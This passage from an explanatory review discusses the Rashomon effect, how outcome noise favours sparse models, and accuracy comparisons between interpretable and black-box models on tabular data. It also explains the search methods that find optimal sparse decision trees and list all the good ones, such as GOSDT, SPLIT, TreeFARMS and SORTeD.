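Here P is the number of distinct patterns and H(pⱼ, pₖ) is the number of cases on which patterns j and k differ. The sums run over all ordered pairs, including each pattern paired with itself.

Suppose four loan applicants are ordered by debt, and the first two repaid while the last two defaulted. If the tolerance allows one error, the cut-off can fall after the first, second or third applicant, which gives three patterns of predictions. Neighbouring patterns differ on one applicant, and the outer two differ on two. The differences add up to 8 over the nine ordered pairs of patterns, so the diversity is 8/(4 × 9), or about 0.22.

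If the best model has training error L₀, diversity is at most 2(L₀ + ε)(1 − L₀ − ε) + 2ε. With ε = 0.03, this limit is 0.21 when the best model is wrong in 5% of cases and 0.50 when it is wrong in 30%. The researchers prove that random flips raise the limit. They don't give a lower limit, so their proof doesn't show whether diversity itself rises.

They tested this on 12 data sets, using sparse trees of depth four and a tolerance of 3%. They flipped up to 25% of outcomes, or less where accuracy was already close to 50%, drew the noise 25 times at each level, and listed the whole Rashomon set each time. On average, the numbers of trees and patterns rose with noise, with up to several hundred trees on some data sets. Diversity also rose on most data sets, but it stayed about the same on the FICO loan data and on a data set about accepting coupons for bars, probably because both were already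 noisy.

Some of this growth may come from the tolerance, which widens as the lowest error rises. In a check on breast cancer data, the researchers set the limit at (1 + ε) times the lowest error, and the software they used for trees typically sets its limit in proportion too. If the lowest error is 5% and ε is 0.05, the limit is 0.25 percentage points above the lowest error. If flips raise the lowest error to 23%, the limit is 1.15 points above it, which leaves room for more models in the set.

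The shorter argument also treats more disagreement as a sign that there could be more good models. Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that a set can contain many patterns that barely differ, or a few that differ a lot. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* measures this for neural networks. The researchers trained pools of 100 networks that differed in one source of randomness: the starting weights, the order of the training cases, or dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. They counted the networks that performed within a tolerance of the best one, and measured the share of test cases on which at least two of those networks disagreed.

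On the three tabular data sets, changing the order of cases or the dropout generally gave larger Rashomon sets and less disagreement. Changing the starting weights often gave the smallest sets and the most disagreement. Disagreement, as the study measured it, is therefore a poor guide to a set's size, even though adding a model to a set can never lower it. The study varied randomness in training but did not change the outcomes, so it does not test whether noisy outcomes enlarge the set.

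### How much simpler should the best model be?

In 2024, Boner, Chen and colleagues, in *Using Noise to Infer Aspects of Simplicity Without Learning*, put a number on the effect. Suppose an analyst minimises error plus a leaf penalty λ for each leaf. After random flips, the expected objective is

(1 − 2ρ) × error + ρ + λ × leaves

Neither adding ρ nor dividing by (1 − 2ρ) changes which tree is chosen. The chosen tree is therefore the one that would be chosen on the clean data with a leaf penalty of λ/(1 − 2ρ).

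Among the three trees in the first section, tree A, with 8 leaves and 190 errors, narrowly beat tree B, with 4 leaves and 195 errors, when the penalty was one error per leaf. If a quarter of the outcomes flip at random, the penalty is in effect two errors per leaf. Errors plus penalty then come to 206 for A, 203 for B and 216 for C, so the best tree is B, which has half as many leaves as A.

Boner and colleagues tested the formula on eight recidivism and credit data sets with up to 30% noise. As noise rose, the best tree shrank roughly as predicted, from five leaves to about two on COMPAS. Accuracy on clean test cases stayed fairly stable. To approximate the expected objective, they combined 250 noisy copies of each data set, which averages out most of the random variation in any single copy. An analyst has only one copy, and they warn that if it contains few cases, its best tree may differ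 from the prediction.

They also prove that, under certain conditions, any model that enters the Rashomon set because of noise is simpler than the best model for the clean data. In nine real recidivism and finance data sets, the trees in the Rashomon set became smaller with added noise. The totals printed with the charts, which appear to count trees, are 905 without added noise, 919 at 10% noise and 417 at 30%. So when the definition of the Rashomon set includes a size penalty, more noise does not always make the set larger. Noise loosens the tolerance, which admits more trees, but it also raises the penalty on each leaf, which excludes large trees.

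For trees with no leaf penalty, the paper analyzes single features instead. Randomly flipping outcomes weakens strong features faster than weak ones, so more features perform nearly as well as the best one, and more of the possible trees use at least one of these features. These trees usually include most of the Rashomon set, but having more of them does not necessarily mean that more are good.

The formula shows how fast the effective penalty grows with noise. An analyst can't use it to conclude that five leaves will be enough, because that would require knowing the best tree for a cleaner data set that nobody has. The formula also only scales a penalty that the analyst chose. If λ is zero, λ/(1 − 2ρ) is also zero, and the most accurate tree for the clean data remains the most accurate in expectation under noise, however large it is.

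### What happens as data grow

Parikh sorts the causes of the Rashomon effect into three groups. Statistical causes are noise and small samples, and their effect shrinks as the number of cases grows. Structural causes, such as important variables that nobody recorded, remain no matter how many cases there are. Procedural causes are the analyst's own choices, including the search method and the model class.

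Noise belongs to the statistical group, so the 2023 argument weakens as the amount of data grows. In the earlier example with a million models, the limit on overfitting falls from 2.8 percentage points with 10,000 cases to about 0.3 with a million. An analyst with that much data has less reason to restrict the class of models. If a large model predicts better, validation will eventually show it, although noise reduces its advantage.

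Whether the Rashomon set also shrinks depends on what the tolerance, ε, represents. With enough data, the analyst can be sure that model A, at 26% error, beats model B, at 28.4%. If ε represents statistical doubt, it should fall towards zero as data accumulate, and B drops out of the set. If ε is the accuracy somebody is willing to give up for a simpler model, a tolerance of 3 points keeps B in the set no matter how much data arrives. The second meaning is the one that matters for choosing a sparse model.

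Parikh points out that restricting the model class can make the Rashomon set larger or smaller. A restriction that excludes the true relationship may leave many approximations that are about equally good, while one that keeps it may shrink the set by removing incorrect models.

Noise also depends on which features the analyst has. Whether someone finds a job after release is part of the noise if the data include only criminal records, but a model can use it if the data also cover employment. Collecting more rows with the same features would not reduce that part of the noise, though adding a feature might. The new feature might fit into a small tree, or it might matter only in combination with many others, in which case a larger model could be more accurate.

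Parikh notes that accuracy and simplicity do conflict when a complex function determines the outcomes without noise. A small model can still do well on clean data if the groups are far apart, as with the cut-offs at σ = 0.2, but this is because of the separation between the groups rather than noise.

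## How much accuracy does sparsity cost on real data?

There are mathematical reasons to look for a small, accurate model, but only tests on real data can show how its accuracy compares with that of a complex one. Rudin claims that very sparse models predict about as well as complicated black-box models on most tabular problems with noisy outcomes. She does not extend this claim to images and language, where she agrees that neural networks perform best.

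Small differences can matter when an organisation makes many decisions. One percentage point of accuracy over 100,000 loan applications is 1,000 more mistakes.

### Rudin's reply to Breiman

Breiman's evidence that simpler models are less accurate came from linear models and CART trees, which Rudin considers too weak to represent simple models in general. In a linear model, each extra year of age changes the score by the same amount, and she knows of no criminal justice or healthcare problem where that is appropriate. CART can fail to find the best tree of a given size.

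She also thinks that few people in either of the two research cultures Breiman described were building readable models and tuning them for accuracy. Statisticians often published models without checking how well they predicted, and machine-learning researchers chose complex models even where simpler ones would have done as well.

Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac (now FICO), published a comment on Breiman's paper. All his models with 27 to 36 characteristics performed equally well on test cases. His scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 connection weights that a colleague had built on the same data. Breiman replied that this was an exception, but Rudin thinks it is the norm.

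Her own experience supports this. From 2007 she worked on predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York City, using dispatchers' trouble tickets and cable records that went back to the 1880s. Boosting and support vector machines did no better than logistic regression. The power engineers could understand the logistic regression model, and their comments helped her team correct the data, which made the predictions more accurate.

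These cases are better evidence for simple kinds of model than for small ones. Hoadley called his model the "Fat Scorecard", and a model with 27 or more characteristics is hard to keep in one's head. Two projects are also too few to show how common such results are.

### Loan default and reoffending

In 2024, Rudin and colleagues used the FICO contest data to compare the 7-leaf tree and the 11-feature GAM from the first section with larger models that use the same 23 features.

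| Model | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random forest | 69.7% |
| Neural network with eight layers | 72.2% |
| Boosted trees | 72.3% |
| Support vector machine with curved boundaries | 72.7% |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% |
| Two-layer additive risk model | 73.8% |
| Tree with 7 leaves | about 72% |
| GAM with 11 features | 72.3% |

The random forest, Breiman's preferred kind of model, is the least accurate. The additive model is the most accurate, and the researchers count it as interpretable, although it is larger than the tree. The tree is about 0.7 points less accurate than the best black-box model and about 1.8 points less accurate than the additive model. Neither difference is firmly established, since the larger models' accuracies each have a margin of about two points across ten test folds.

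The contest organisers had expected that no model would be both interpretable and accurate on these data. Rudin and colleagues conclude that if interpretable models succeed even here, they could succeed on a much broader range of problems. But the data seem to cover only applicants at high risk of default, and no method is much more than 73% accurate. Sparse models should do well on noisy problems like this one, so their success here is little evidence of how they would do on problems where accurate prediction is possible.

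In *TT-SPARSE*, Soegeng, Modi and Peyrin (2026) fitted several kinds of model to predict reoffending, using COMPAS records of 4,966 people, half of whom reoffended. They measured each model's AUC, the chance that it gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen person who reoffended than to a randomly chosen person who did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

The paper's own rule model reached an AUC of 0.730 with about nine conditions. TabM, a neural network for tabular data used as the black-box comparison, reached 0.731. RuleFit, an older rule method, reached 0.727 with about 31 conditions. An optimal sparse decision tree with about 13 conditions reached only 0.677. All four models were fitted to the same records, and their results do not measure the accuracy of the proprietary COMPAS score.

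Nine conditions were enough to match a neural network on this data set, but a small tree appeared to lose more than 0.05. The study's 27 other data sets show whether either result is typical.

### Where the gaps occur

TT-Sparse is a small neural network that can be converted into rules. Each node takes a few yes-or-no inputs and gives a yes-or-no output. The researchers list the output for every combination of inputs, then shorten that list into an equivalent formula made of "and", "or" and "not". The final score is the sum of weights for these rules and for single features. In a model for heart disease, for example, chest pain during exercise adds 0.97 to the score. The model's size is its total number of conditions.

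The table gives the AUC of TabM and TT-Sparse on all 14 data sets with yes-or-no outcomes. A positive gap means TabM did better.

| Data set | Cases | TabM | TT-Sparse | Gap | Conditions in TT-Sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 1,000 | 0.733 | 0.792 | −0.06 | 54 |
| Blood donation | 748 | 0.719 | 0.755 | −0.04 | 15 |
| Diabetes | 768 | 0.796 | 0.821 | −0.03 | 14 |
| Heart disease | 918 | 0.924 | 0.931 | −0.01 | 11 |
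| Credit card default | 13,272 | 0.788 | 0.792 | 0.00 | 128 |
| COMPAS | 4,966 | 0.731 | 0.730 | 0.00 | 9 |
| Income | 48,842 | 0.923 | 0.915 | 0.01 | 152 |
| Bank marketing | 45,210 | 0.935 | 0.910 | 0.03 | 112 |
| California housing | 20,640 | 0.967 | 0.931 | 0.04 | 62 |
| Eye movements | 7,608 | 0.680 | 0.631 | 0.05 | 76 |
| Electricity | 38,474 | 0.967 | 0.882 | 0.08 | 99 |
| Jungle chess | 44,819 | 0.997 | 0.892 | 0.11 | 262 |
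| Road safety | 111,762 | 0.885 | 0.776 | 0.11 | 236 |
| Forest cover | 423,680 | 0.980 | 0.855 | 0.12 | 194 |

The rules match the network on credit, health and reoffending, which are the problems Rudin has in mind. They fall far behind on jungle chess and forest cover, but this also fits her claim, because TabM's near-perfect scores show that there is little noise. Eye movements and road safety fit it less well, because the rules trail TabM by 0.05 and 0.11 even though TabM is far from perfect on both.

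The four largest gaps all occur on data sets with more than 38,000 cases. This fits the idea that noise favours simple models mainly when data are scarce, though the income data are an exception.

The models in the table are also often too big to read. Soegeng and colleagues take 50 conditions as the most that people can follow, and TT-Sparse stays below that on only four of the 14 data sets: blood donation, diabetes, heart disease and COMPAS. It matches or beats TabM on all four, but the researchers tested on a fifth of each data set, fewer than 200 people for all but COMPAS. A test that small could easily miss a gap of a few hundredths. The sizes are for the version of each model the researchers selected as best, and a smaller version might do nearly as well.

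All three researchers also belong to a company that sells TT-Sparse, so the comparison is not a neutral one.

### Do optimal trees lose more?

The optimal trees in this study come from GOSDT, which searches for the tree with the lowest sum of error and a penalty on leaves. These trees were usually the smallest models and often had the lowest AUC. On the bank data, a tree with about five conditions had an AUC of 0.666, compared with 0.935 for TabM. On credit card default, a tree with six conditions had an AUC of 0.701, compared with 0.788 for TabM. On average, GOSDT ranked last of the nine interpretable methods on the yes-or-no problems.

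Part of that gap comes from the leaf penalty. The lowest value that Soegeng and colleagues tried was 0.005, so each extra leaf had to prevent errors in at least 0.5% of the training cases, or about 180 customers in the bank data. A lower penalty would have allowed larger and possibly better trees.

The choice of AUC may explain more of it. The researchers' example GOSDT tree gives a class at each leaf, without a probability. A tree could have four leaves of 100 people each, in which 20, 40, 60 and 80 people reoffend. It would predict reoffending in the last two leaves and be right about 280 of the 400 people. Its AUC would be 0.70 if it gave only a yes or no, and 0.75 if it gave each leaf's share of reoffenders as a risk, although no decision would change.

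If the tree's AUC of 0.677 on COMPAS comes from yes-or-no outputs, it means the tree was right about 68% of the time, because half the people in those data reoffended. That could be close to the other models' accuracy.

The effect can be larger when one outcome is rare. About 12% of the customers in the bank data accepted the offer. A tree that identified 35% of them and correctly classified 98% of the others would be about 91% accurate but have an AUC of only 0.665.

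A larger comparison found a much smaller loss of accuracy, though it measured accuracy differently. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested sixteen interpretable methods on 216 real data sets, 79 of which had yes-or-no outcomes. For those 79, they used the F1 score, which combines the share of "yes" predictions that are correct with the share of actual "yes" cases that the model finds. GOSDT's trees were significantly smaller than ordinary greedy trees limited to a depth of six and scored only slightly worse, but they took about 100 times as long to fit.

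Billa and colleagues compared interpretable methods with each other but not with black-box models, so their study cannot show how much accuracy is lost by choosing an interpretable model. On yes-or-no problems, the choice of interpretable method mattered little. Explainable boosting machines (EBMs), which are GAMs fitted by boosting, had a slight lead. Naive Bayes, which treats features as independent, did badly, and the other methods overlapped too much to rank. The researchers also tried and failed to predict the best method from properties of the data, such as size, class balance and overlap between classes.

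### Predicting amounts

The choice of method mattered much more on the 137 data sets where the outcome was a number, such as a price. EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, did best, and plain linear models were near the bottom. A likely reason is that a yes-or-no prediction only has to fall on the correct side of a cut-off, while any error in a predicted number lowers the measured accuracy.

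Sparsity itself did not always reduce accuracy. Lasso, a linear method that sets many coefficients to zero, used fewer features than ordinary linear regression and predicted about as well. When the researchers added squares and products of features as candidate terms, lasso became more accurate but used many more terms.

Symbolic regression did very well on small data sets, but its relative performance declined as the number of cases grew. Giving it more time did not help. Its formulas stayed short even when the data could support longer ones, and Billa and colleagues suspect that its strict preference for short formulas kept it from capturing finer patterns. If they are right, sparsity reduces accuracy more on these problems as the amount of data grows.

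Soegeng and colleagues did include a black-box model, TabM, for predicting amounts. On bike rentals, the best rule model explained 74% of the variation and TabM explained 95%. On the crime data, RuleFit used about 79 conditions and explained 65%, the same as TabM. The previous section's argument from noise was mostly about yes-or-no outcomes, and these results are a reason to test it before extending it to amounts.

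### Two results from surgery

Medical registries can be large enough to measure small differences in accuracy precisely. Yesil Science's *Simple models match complex AI in surgery risk* (2026) reports on a medRxiv preprint that compared models for predicting patient outcomes in the 30 days after surgery. The models were trained on 4,995,670 operations from 2018 to 2022 and tested on 963,565 operations from 2024. All of them used the same 69 clinician-reviewed variables.

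A neural network called FT-Transformer had the highest AUC for all four outcomes, ranging from 0.755 to 0.955. Logistic regression's AUC was 0.010 to 0.030 lower. Yesil Science concludes that hospitals have no reason to pay for the complex model. At the largest gap, 0.030, the network correctly orders three more of every 100 pairs in which one patient had the outcome and the other did not. Whether that improvement is worth the money depends on how a hospital uses the ranking.

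The small gap is striking because five million cases should be enough to reveal any advantage a complex model has. But a logistic regression with 69 variables is not sparse, so the result does not show how much accuracy a one-page score would lose.

Existing short scores can do much worse than complex models. *Integration of intraoperative data in interpretable machine learning models* uses data from 57,055 operations to predict serious kidney injury afterwards. Boosted trees reached an AUC of 0.891 using only information from before the operation. An adapted version of an existing kidney-risk score reached 0.719, and a single cut-off on the scale anaesthetists use to grade patients' general health reached 0.723.

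Sparsity is one possible cause of this large gap. Another is that the boosted trees were trained on these patients' records, while the short scores came from elsewhere. To separate the two causes, researchers would have to fit a new short score to the same records.

### Have tabular foundation models reopened the gap?

Most of the black-box models discussed so far learn each data set from scratch, but a tabular foundation model does most of its learning beforehand. TabPFN, an early example, is a neural network trained on millions of artificial data sets. An analyst gives it cases with known outcomes along with the new cases, and it predicts the missing outcomes in one pass, without further training. The first version handled up to 1,000 cases. TabPFN-2.5 handles up to 50,000, and another such model, TabICL, handles up to 500,000.

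This could weaken the argument from noise, because a network already trained on millions of tables depends less on the cases at hand and may overfit them less.

*Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) compared such networks with other methods on four collections of data sets. One was TabArena-Lite, a reduced version of the continually updated benchmark TabArena. The table shows average accuracy in per cent for some of the methods.

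| Method | CC-18 (69 data sets) | TabArena-Lite (38) | TALENT (181) | BeyondArena (98) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabICLv2, foundation model | 87.2 | 88.0 | 83.0 | 83.9 |
| TabPFNv2, foundation model | 86.5 | 88.0 | 82.5 | 83.5 |
| CatBoost, boosted trees | 84.9 | 86.6 | 79.9 | 82.4 |
| EBM | 84.0 | 86.5 | 77.9 | 82.5 |
| Logistic regression | 76.4 | 80.6 | 73.8 | 78.0 |

EBMs came within a point of CatBoost on three collections and within two on the fourth. TabICLv2 beat EBMs by 1.4 to 5.1 points. So the gap between interpretable and black-box models has widened, at least on average and for small tables (the models trained on at most 1,600 cases). Logistic regression trailed by 6 to 11 points, which supports Rudin's view that linear models are often too simple.

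The averages mix noisy and nearly noiseless problems, so they do not directly test her claim. The comparison also includes no small trees or scoring systems. An EBM can be read one feature at a time, but it may use every feature and have many steps in each curve.

### What the inspectable versions give up

Eisenberg and colleagues try to keep the accuracy of a foundation model, TabICLv2, while making its predictions easier to check. They use it to build a separate linear model for each person. They fit one linear model to TabICLv2's predictions for the whole data set. For each new person, they find the 400 training cases that TabICLv2 represents as most similar, and fit a second linear model to the first one's errors on those cases. They add the two models together to make the prediction, so the combined coefficients show exactly how much each feature contributes to the person's score.

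The method, TICL³, scores only 0.3 to 1.6 points lower than TabICLv2. But every applicant gets different coefficients, so there is no single set of rules an auditor could read in advance. The coefficients also don't show why the network chose those 400 cases. Eisenberg and colleagues warn that a feature with a coefficient of zero may still have affected the prediction by influencing which cases the network chose.

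On ten data sets, the shared linear model alone was right 76% of the time, and adding the correction that changes from person to person raised this to 90%. A faster version blends linear models fit in advance, but in 44% of the real cases the researchers examined, its coefficients were all zero, leaving the prediction unexplained.

KernelICL, the method introduced in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (Miftachov, Charron and Valentin, 2026), shows the user past cases instead of coefficients. It predicts with a weighted average of those cases' known outcomes, so a doctor could see which earlier patients counted and by how much. A neural network still determines which patients are similar, and that part remains a black box.

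Miftachov and colleagues report accuracy on par with existing foundation models on 55 data sets. In a comparison by Eisenberg and colleagues, a version of KernelICL trailed TabICLv2 by 0.5 to 4.6 points, perhaps partly because KernelICL builds on an earlier version of TabICL.

Both methods let a person inspect one prediction at a time. Neither produces a sparse model such as a seven-leaf tree, which a person can use to work out the prediction for anyone.

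### Recht's view that neural networks have won

In *Predictive Models Are Never Clean*, the machine-learning researcher Ben Recht (2026) revisits problems that Breiman worked on as a consultant, such as forecasting ozone levels, recognising speech and finding the sources of delay in criminal trials. Recht thinks that anyone today would collect data and fit a neural network for each of them, and that nobody still needs convincing that this works better.

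Rudin uses ozone forecasting, from the same list, as an example of a noisy problem, where she expects a simple model to do well. Recht gives no test scores and relies partly on how students in his seminar reacted. The measurements above support him on average, but the lead is often small and nearly disappears on COMPAS.

He also doubts that people can learn much by inspecting a network's weights, which he compares to reading a book by looking at the bits of its zip file. He thinks that nearly everything worth interpreting is in the data and the training objective, and that a better understanding has to come from new data, especially from experiments.

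The comparison does not apply to a seven-leaf tree, because a loan officer can read exactly which conditions lead to a refusal. But Recht's wider point still holds for small models. Other trees with different conditions may predict equally well, so reading one shows how the lender decides but not why people default. Rudin also accepts this limit, and uses past crimes to predict future ones without regarding them as the cause.

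### What "equally accurate" leaves out

Two models can count as equally accurate because the tolerance is wide. In the experiment on 38 data sets, it was five percentage points, which allows up to 5,000 extra mistakes in 100,000 decisions. Models can also look equally accurate because the test is too small. If two models make different predictions on 10% of cases and one is a percentage point more accurate, the difference reaches twice its standard error only with about 4,000 test cases. A study with 500 test cases will usually find no significant difference, even though there is one.

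Accuracy can also hide large differences between models when one outcome is rare. In the bank data, a model that predicts "no" for every customer is right 88% of the time but useless for deciding whom to call.

Calibration matters when the size of the risk affects a decision. A model is calibrated if, among people to whom it assigns a 30% risk, about 30% default. Suppose 300 of 1,000 applicants will default. One model assigns each applicant a 10% risk and another assigns each a 30% risk, so both predict that everyone will repay. They are equally accurate, but a bank that relies on the first will set aside money for 100 defaults instead of 300. Small trees also distinguish few levels of risk. A tree with seven leaves can assign at most seven, so a bank could not use it to set more than seven interest rates.

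Billa and colleagues repeated their yes-or-no comparison with the Brier score, which is sensitive to calibration because it averages the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. They still found no stable ranking of interpretable methods. The study included no black-box models, so it doesn't show whether sparse models are worse calibrated than black-box models.

Models with the same overall accuracy can also differ in how their errors are spread across groups. Among 90,000 majority and 10,000 minority applicants, a model that misclassifies 20% of each group makes 20,000 mistakes, and a model that misclassifies 19% of the majority and 29% of the minority makes the same number. A benchmark that reports only one accuracy score per data set would give both models the same score.

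A size penalty can make this worse. With 100,000 training cases and a leaf penalty of 0.005, an extra leaf has to prevent at least 500 errors. If one more split would prevent 400 errors, all in the minority, it would lower the minority's error rate by four percentage points but raise overall accuracy by only 0.4 points, so the search would reject it.

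## How are all the good sparse decision trees found?

The accuracy of a small tree depends on both the data and the search that produced it. CART, the method behind Breiman's single trees, builds a tree from the top down and never revisits a split. In *Optimal Sparse Decision Trees*, Hu, Rudin and Seltzer (2019) point out that if such a method makes a bad split near the top, it may need many more splits to correct it, so the tree ends up larger and less accurate. Newer methods can find the best tree, and since 2022 researchers have been able to list all the good ones.

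### How a greedy search goes wrong

Suppose a lender has records of 400 loans, half of which ended in default. The table counts them by the borrower's job and the purpose of the loan.

| Job | Purpose | Defaulted | Repaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salaried | Personal | 10 | 90 |
| Salaried | Business | 90 | 10 |
| Self-employed | Personal | 90 | 10 |
| Self-employed | Business | 10 | 90 |

The lender also knows who missed a payment last year. In every row, half of the defaulters and 30% of those who repaid had missed one.

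Job doesn't help predict default on its own, because half of each group defaulted, and the same is true of purpose. Missed payments help a little, since predicting default for everyone who missed a payment gives 160 errors, compared with 200 for making the same prediction about everybody. CART therefore splits on missed payments first. Within each of the resulting groups, splitting on job or purpose alone still wouldn't improve the predictions, so CART can stop there. If it continued, it would need eight leaves to get down to 40 errors, while a tree that splits on job and then on purpose needs only four.

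Real data are rarely this difficult. *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (Babbar, McTavish and colleagues, 2025) cites comparisons in which optimal trees were on average 1–2 percentage points more accurate than greedy ones, with gaps of up to 10 points on some data sets.

### Why not try every tree?

To avoid CART's mistake, a search has to compare whole trees. The methods described here all use the penalised cost from the first section, which is simplest to follow when we count it in errors:

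cost = errors + γ × leaves

Here γ is the leaf penalty λ multiplied by the number of training cases. With λ = 0.02 and 400 loans, each leaf adds as much to the total as eight errors. The total is 160 + 16 = 176 for CART's tree, 40 + 32 = 72 for the tree that uses job and purpose, and 208 for a single leaf.

With three features, a computer could check every tree, but the number of trees grows very quickly. A tree is either a leaf or a split on one of p features with a smaller tree on each side, so the number of trees of depth at most d is

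N(d, p) = 1 + p × N(d − 1, p − 1)²

For 20 yes-or-no features and depth four, this gives the 8.4 × 10¹⁸ trees mentioned in the first section, without counting different predictions in the leaves. A computer that checked a billion trees per second would need about 265 years to check them all. Heile and colleagues attribute the count of 8.4 × 10¹⁸ to Hu and colleagues, but the table in Hu and colleagues' paper lists 9.2 × 10²⁸. That number is too large because their formula mistakenly allows 16 conditions on the fourth level of a tree, which has room for only eight.

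Laurent Hyafil and Ronald Rivest proved in 1976 that finding an optimal tree is NP-hard, but many real data sets are easier than the worst case. According to *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees*, recent methods can typically find an optimal tree of limited size in seconds.

The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes two main families of methods. One translates the problem into equations for a general-purpose solver. This is versatile, but *Scaling Optimal Classification Trees via Adaptive Feature and Sample Reduction* (2026) notes that the equations need variables for each training case, which limits the size of problem a solver can handle. The other combines dynamic programming with branch and bound, and the methods for listing Rashomon sets of trees grew out of it.

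### Discarding trees without examining them

Dynamic programming treats the two sides of a split as separate problems. Once we have split on job, the best way to classify salaried borrowers doesn't depend on how we classify the self-employed. The lowest objective value for a group of cases is therefore either the value of making the group a leaf or the lowest total, over all possible splits, of the best values for the two sides, whichever is lower.

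The same group can turn up many times. Splitting on job and then purpose produces the same four groups as splitting on purpose and then job, so the computer can solve each group once and store the answer. *Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* (Lin, Zhong and colleagues, 2020) presents GOSDT, a method that labels each stored answer with the cases in the group so that it can reuse the answer even when quite different conditions pick out the same people.

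Branch and bound saves more work by keeping track of the lowest score found so far and discarding any set of trees that cannot beat it. Suppose the computer has found the tree that scores 72, with a maximum depth of two, and is now searching trees that split on missed payments first.

- Of the 160 borrowers who missed a payment, 100 defaulted and 60 repaid. As a single leaf, this group costs 60 + 8 = 68. Splitting it by job or purpose still leaves 60 errors and adds a leaf, which makes 76. The lowest cost for this group is therefore 68.
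- The other 240 borrowers need at least one leaf, which costs 8.

Every tree that starts with missed payments therefore has a score of at least 76. The computer can discard all of them without working out how to treat the 240 borrowers.

Other bounds tighten the estimate. Some borrowers have identical features but different outcomes, so no tree can classify all of them correctly. Among the 240, any tree makes at least 24 errors for this reason, which raises the minimum for that group from 8 to 32. Hu and colleagues also prove that in an optimal tree, every split must apply to at least a fraction 2λ of the cases. A leaf with m cases makes at most m/2 errors, so splitting it can prevent at most m/2, and it must prevent at least γ to offset the penalty for the extra leaf. In the loan example, a split must therefore apply to at least 16 borrowers.

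When the search finishes, the analyst has a proof that no tree within the depth limit has a lower objective value. CART provides no such proof. If the analyst stops GOSDT early, it reports how far the tree could be from the optimum. But *Anytime Optimal Decision Tree Learning with Continuous Features* (2026) states that interrupted dynamic programming typically leaves an incomplete or unbalanced tree, which can be worse than a greedy one.

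### Searching thoroughly only near the top

In their 2021 survey, Rudin and colleagues called it a lofty goal to optimise trees as fast as CART builds them. Babbar and colleagues came close by giving up the proof that a tree is optimal. They examined Rashomon sets of trees and found that splits near the leaves more often matched those a greedy method would choose, so a thorough search matters most near the top.

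Their method, SPLIT, tries every combination of splits down to a chosen depth and completes each tree greedily. It then replaces the greedy parts of the best of these trees with optimal subtrees. In the loan example, searching only the first level thoroughly is enough. If the first split is on job, a greedy method picks purpose on both sides and the tree has a cost of 72, compared with 176 if the first split is on missed payments.

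On bike-rental data, SPLIT took about ten seconds and GOSDT about a thousand. A faster version, LicketySPLIT, usually took about a second. It tries every split at one level, keeps the one with the best greedy completion, and repeats this on each side. Its running time grows at most in proportion to n × k² × d², where n is the number of cases, k the number of features and d the depth. On test cases, both methods had penalised losses similar to GOSDT's.

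Neither method is guaranteed to find the best tree. If default depended on three conditions the way it depends on job and purpose here, then after one level of thorough search, the greedy method would face the same problem as CART.

### From one best tree to all the good ones

TreeFARMS, published by Xin and colleagues in 2022, was the first method to list the whole Rashomon set of sparse trees. It runs GOSDT once to find the lowest objective value and multiplies that value by 1 + ε to set a limit. Then it searches again and discards only trees that cannot meet the limit.

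A wider tolerance can require more computation even when it adds no trees. In the loan example, a tolerance of 5% sets the limit at 75.6, so the lower bound of 76 still rules out every tree that starts with missed payments. A tolerance of 10% raises the limit to 79.2, which is above that bound. The computer then has to use a tighter bound or examine the other 240 borrowers. Their lowest objective value is 108, so these trees are still ruled out.

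TreeFARMS also has to turn off some of GOSDT's shortcuts. These shortcuts depend on the fact that every final split in an optimal tree prevents enough errors to offset the penalty for its extra leaf. Good trees that aren't optimal may contain final splits that prevent too few errors to do this.

The remaining difficulty is storage, since the set may contain billions of trees. TreeFARMS groups the possible subtrees for each set of cases by objective value and stores each group once. Xin and colleagues illustrate this by splitting ten cases in half, with objective values expressed as shares of the data set and a limit of 0.40.

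| Side | Cost | Subtrees with that cost |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.30 | 1 |
| Left | 0.20 | 2 |
| Left | 0.10 | 2 |
| Right | 0.20 | 1 |
| Right | 0.10 | 2 |

Five left subtrees and three right ones make 15 trees, but there are only six pairs of costs to check. Only the pair 0.30 + 0.20 exceeds the limit, and it accounts for one tree, so 14 trees belong to the set. Grouping trees by cost avoids many more checks on real data, because the number of errors is always whole and millions of trees can share the same cost.

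Xin and colleagues also tested whether an analyst could match TreeFARMS by fitting many trees to random subsets of the data, or by sampling trees with a Bayesian method. On Monk2, a small benchmark, the Bayesian method produced 488 distinct trees in 46 seconds, while TreeFARMS found about 10⁸ trees in the Rashomon set. Most of the trees from the sampling methods were not good enough to belong to the Rashomon set. Refitting a model many times is therefore a poor way to learn how many good alternatives exist.

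### Listing the trees in order

The analyst must choose the tolerance before running TreeFARMS. If it is too small, the list may contain only a few trees, and if it is too large, the computer may run out of memory. An interrupted run may also have missed the best trees, because TreeFARMS does not find trees in order from best to worst.

SORTeD, a method from Delft University of Technology, lists trees in order of objective value, lowest first, so the analyst can stop after the best 100 or the best 10,000. For each split, it keeps a sorted list of subtrees for each side. Suppose the two best subtrees have values of 0.10 and 0.40 on the left, and 0.10 and 0.32 on the right. The best tree combines the first subtree from each list, for a total of 0.20. To find the next tree, SORTeD replaces one of these subtrees with the second on its list, which gives 0.10 + 0.32 = 0.42 or 0.40 + 0.10 = 0.50.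 It picks the tree with 0.42 and keeps the one with 0.50 for later. It computes further subtrees only when needed.

SORTeD also has a shortcut for the bottom two levels of a tree. If we know how many defaulters are salaried, and how many of those borrowed for business, subtraction gives the number who borrowed for personal reasons. From a table of such counts, it can calculate the errors of every tree of depth two without going through the cases again.

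In tests on 30 data sets, SORTeD was up to 100 times as fast as TreeFARMS and typically used about a tenth of the memory. Both methods list the Rashomon set exactly, and in the worst case the computation they need grows exponentially with tree depth.

### RESPLIT's approximation

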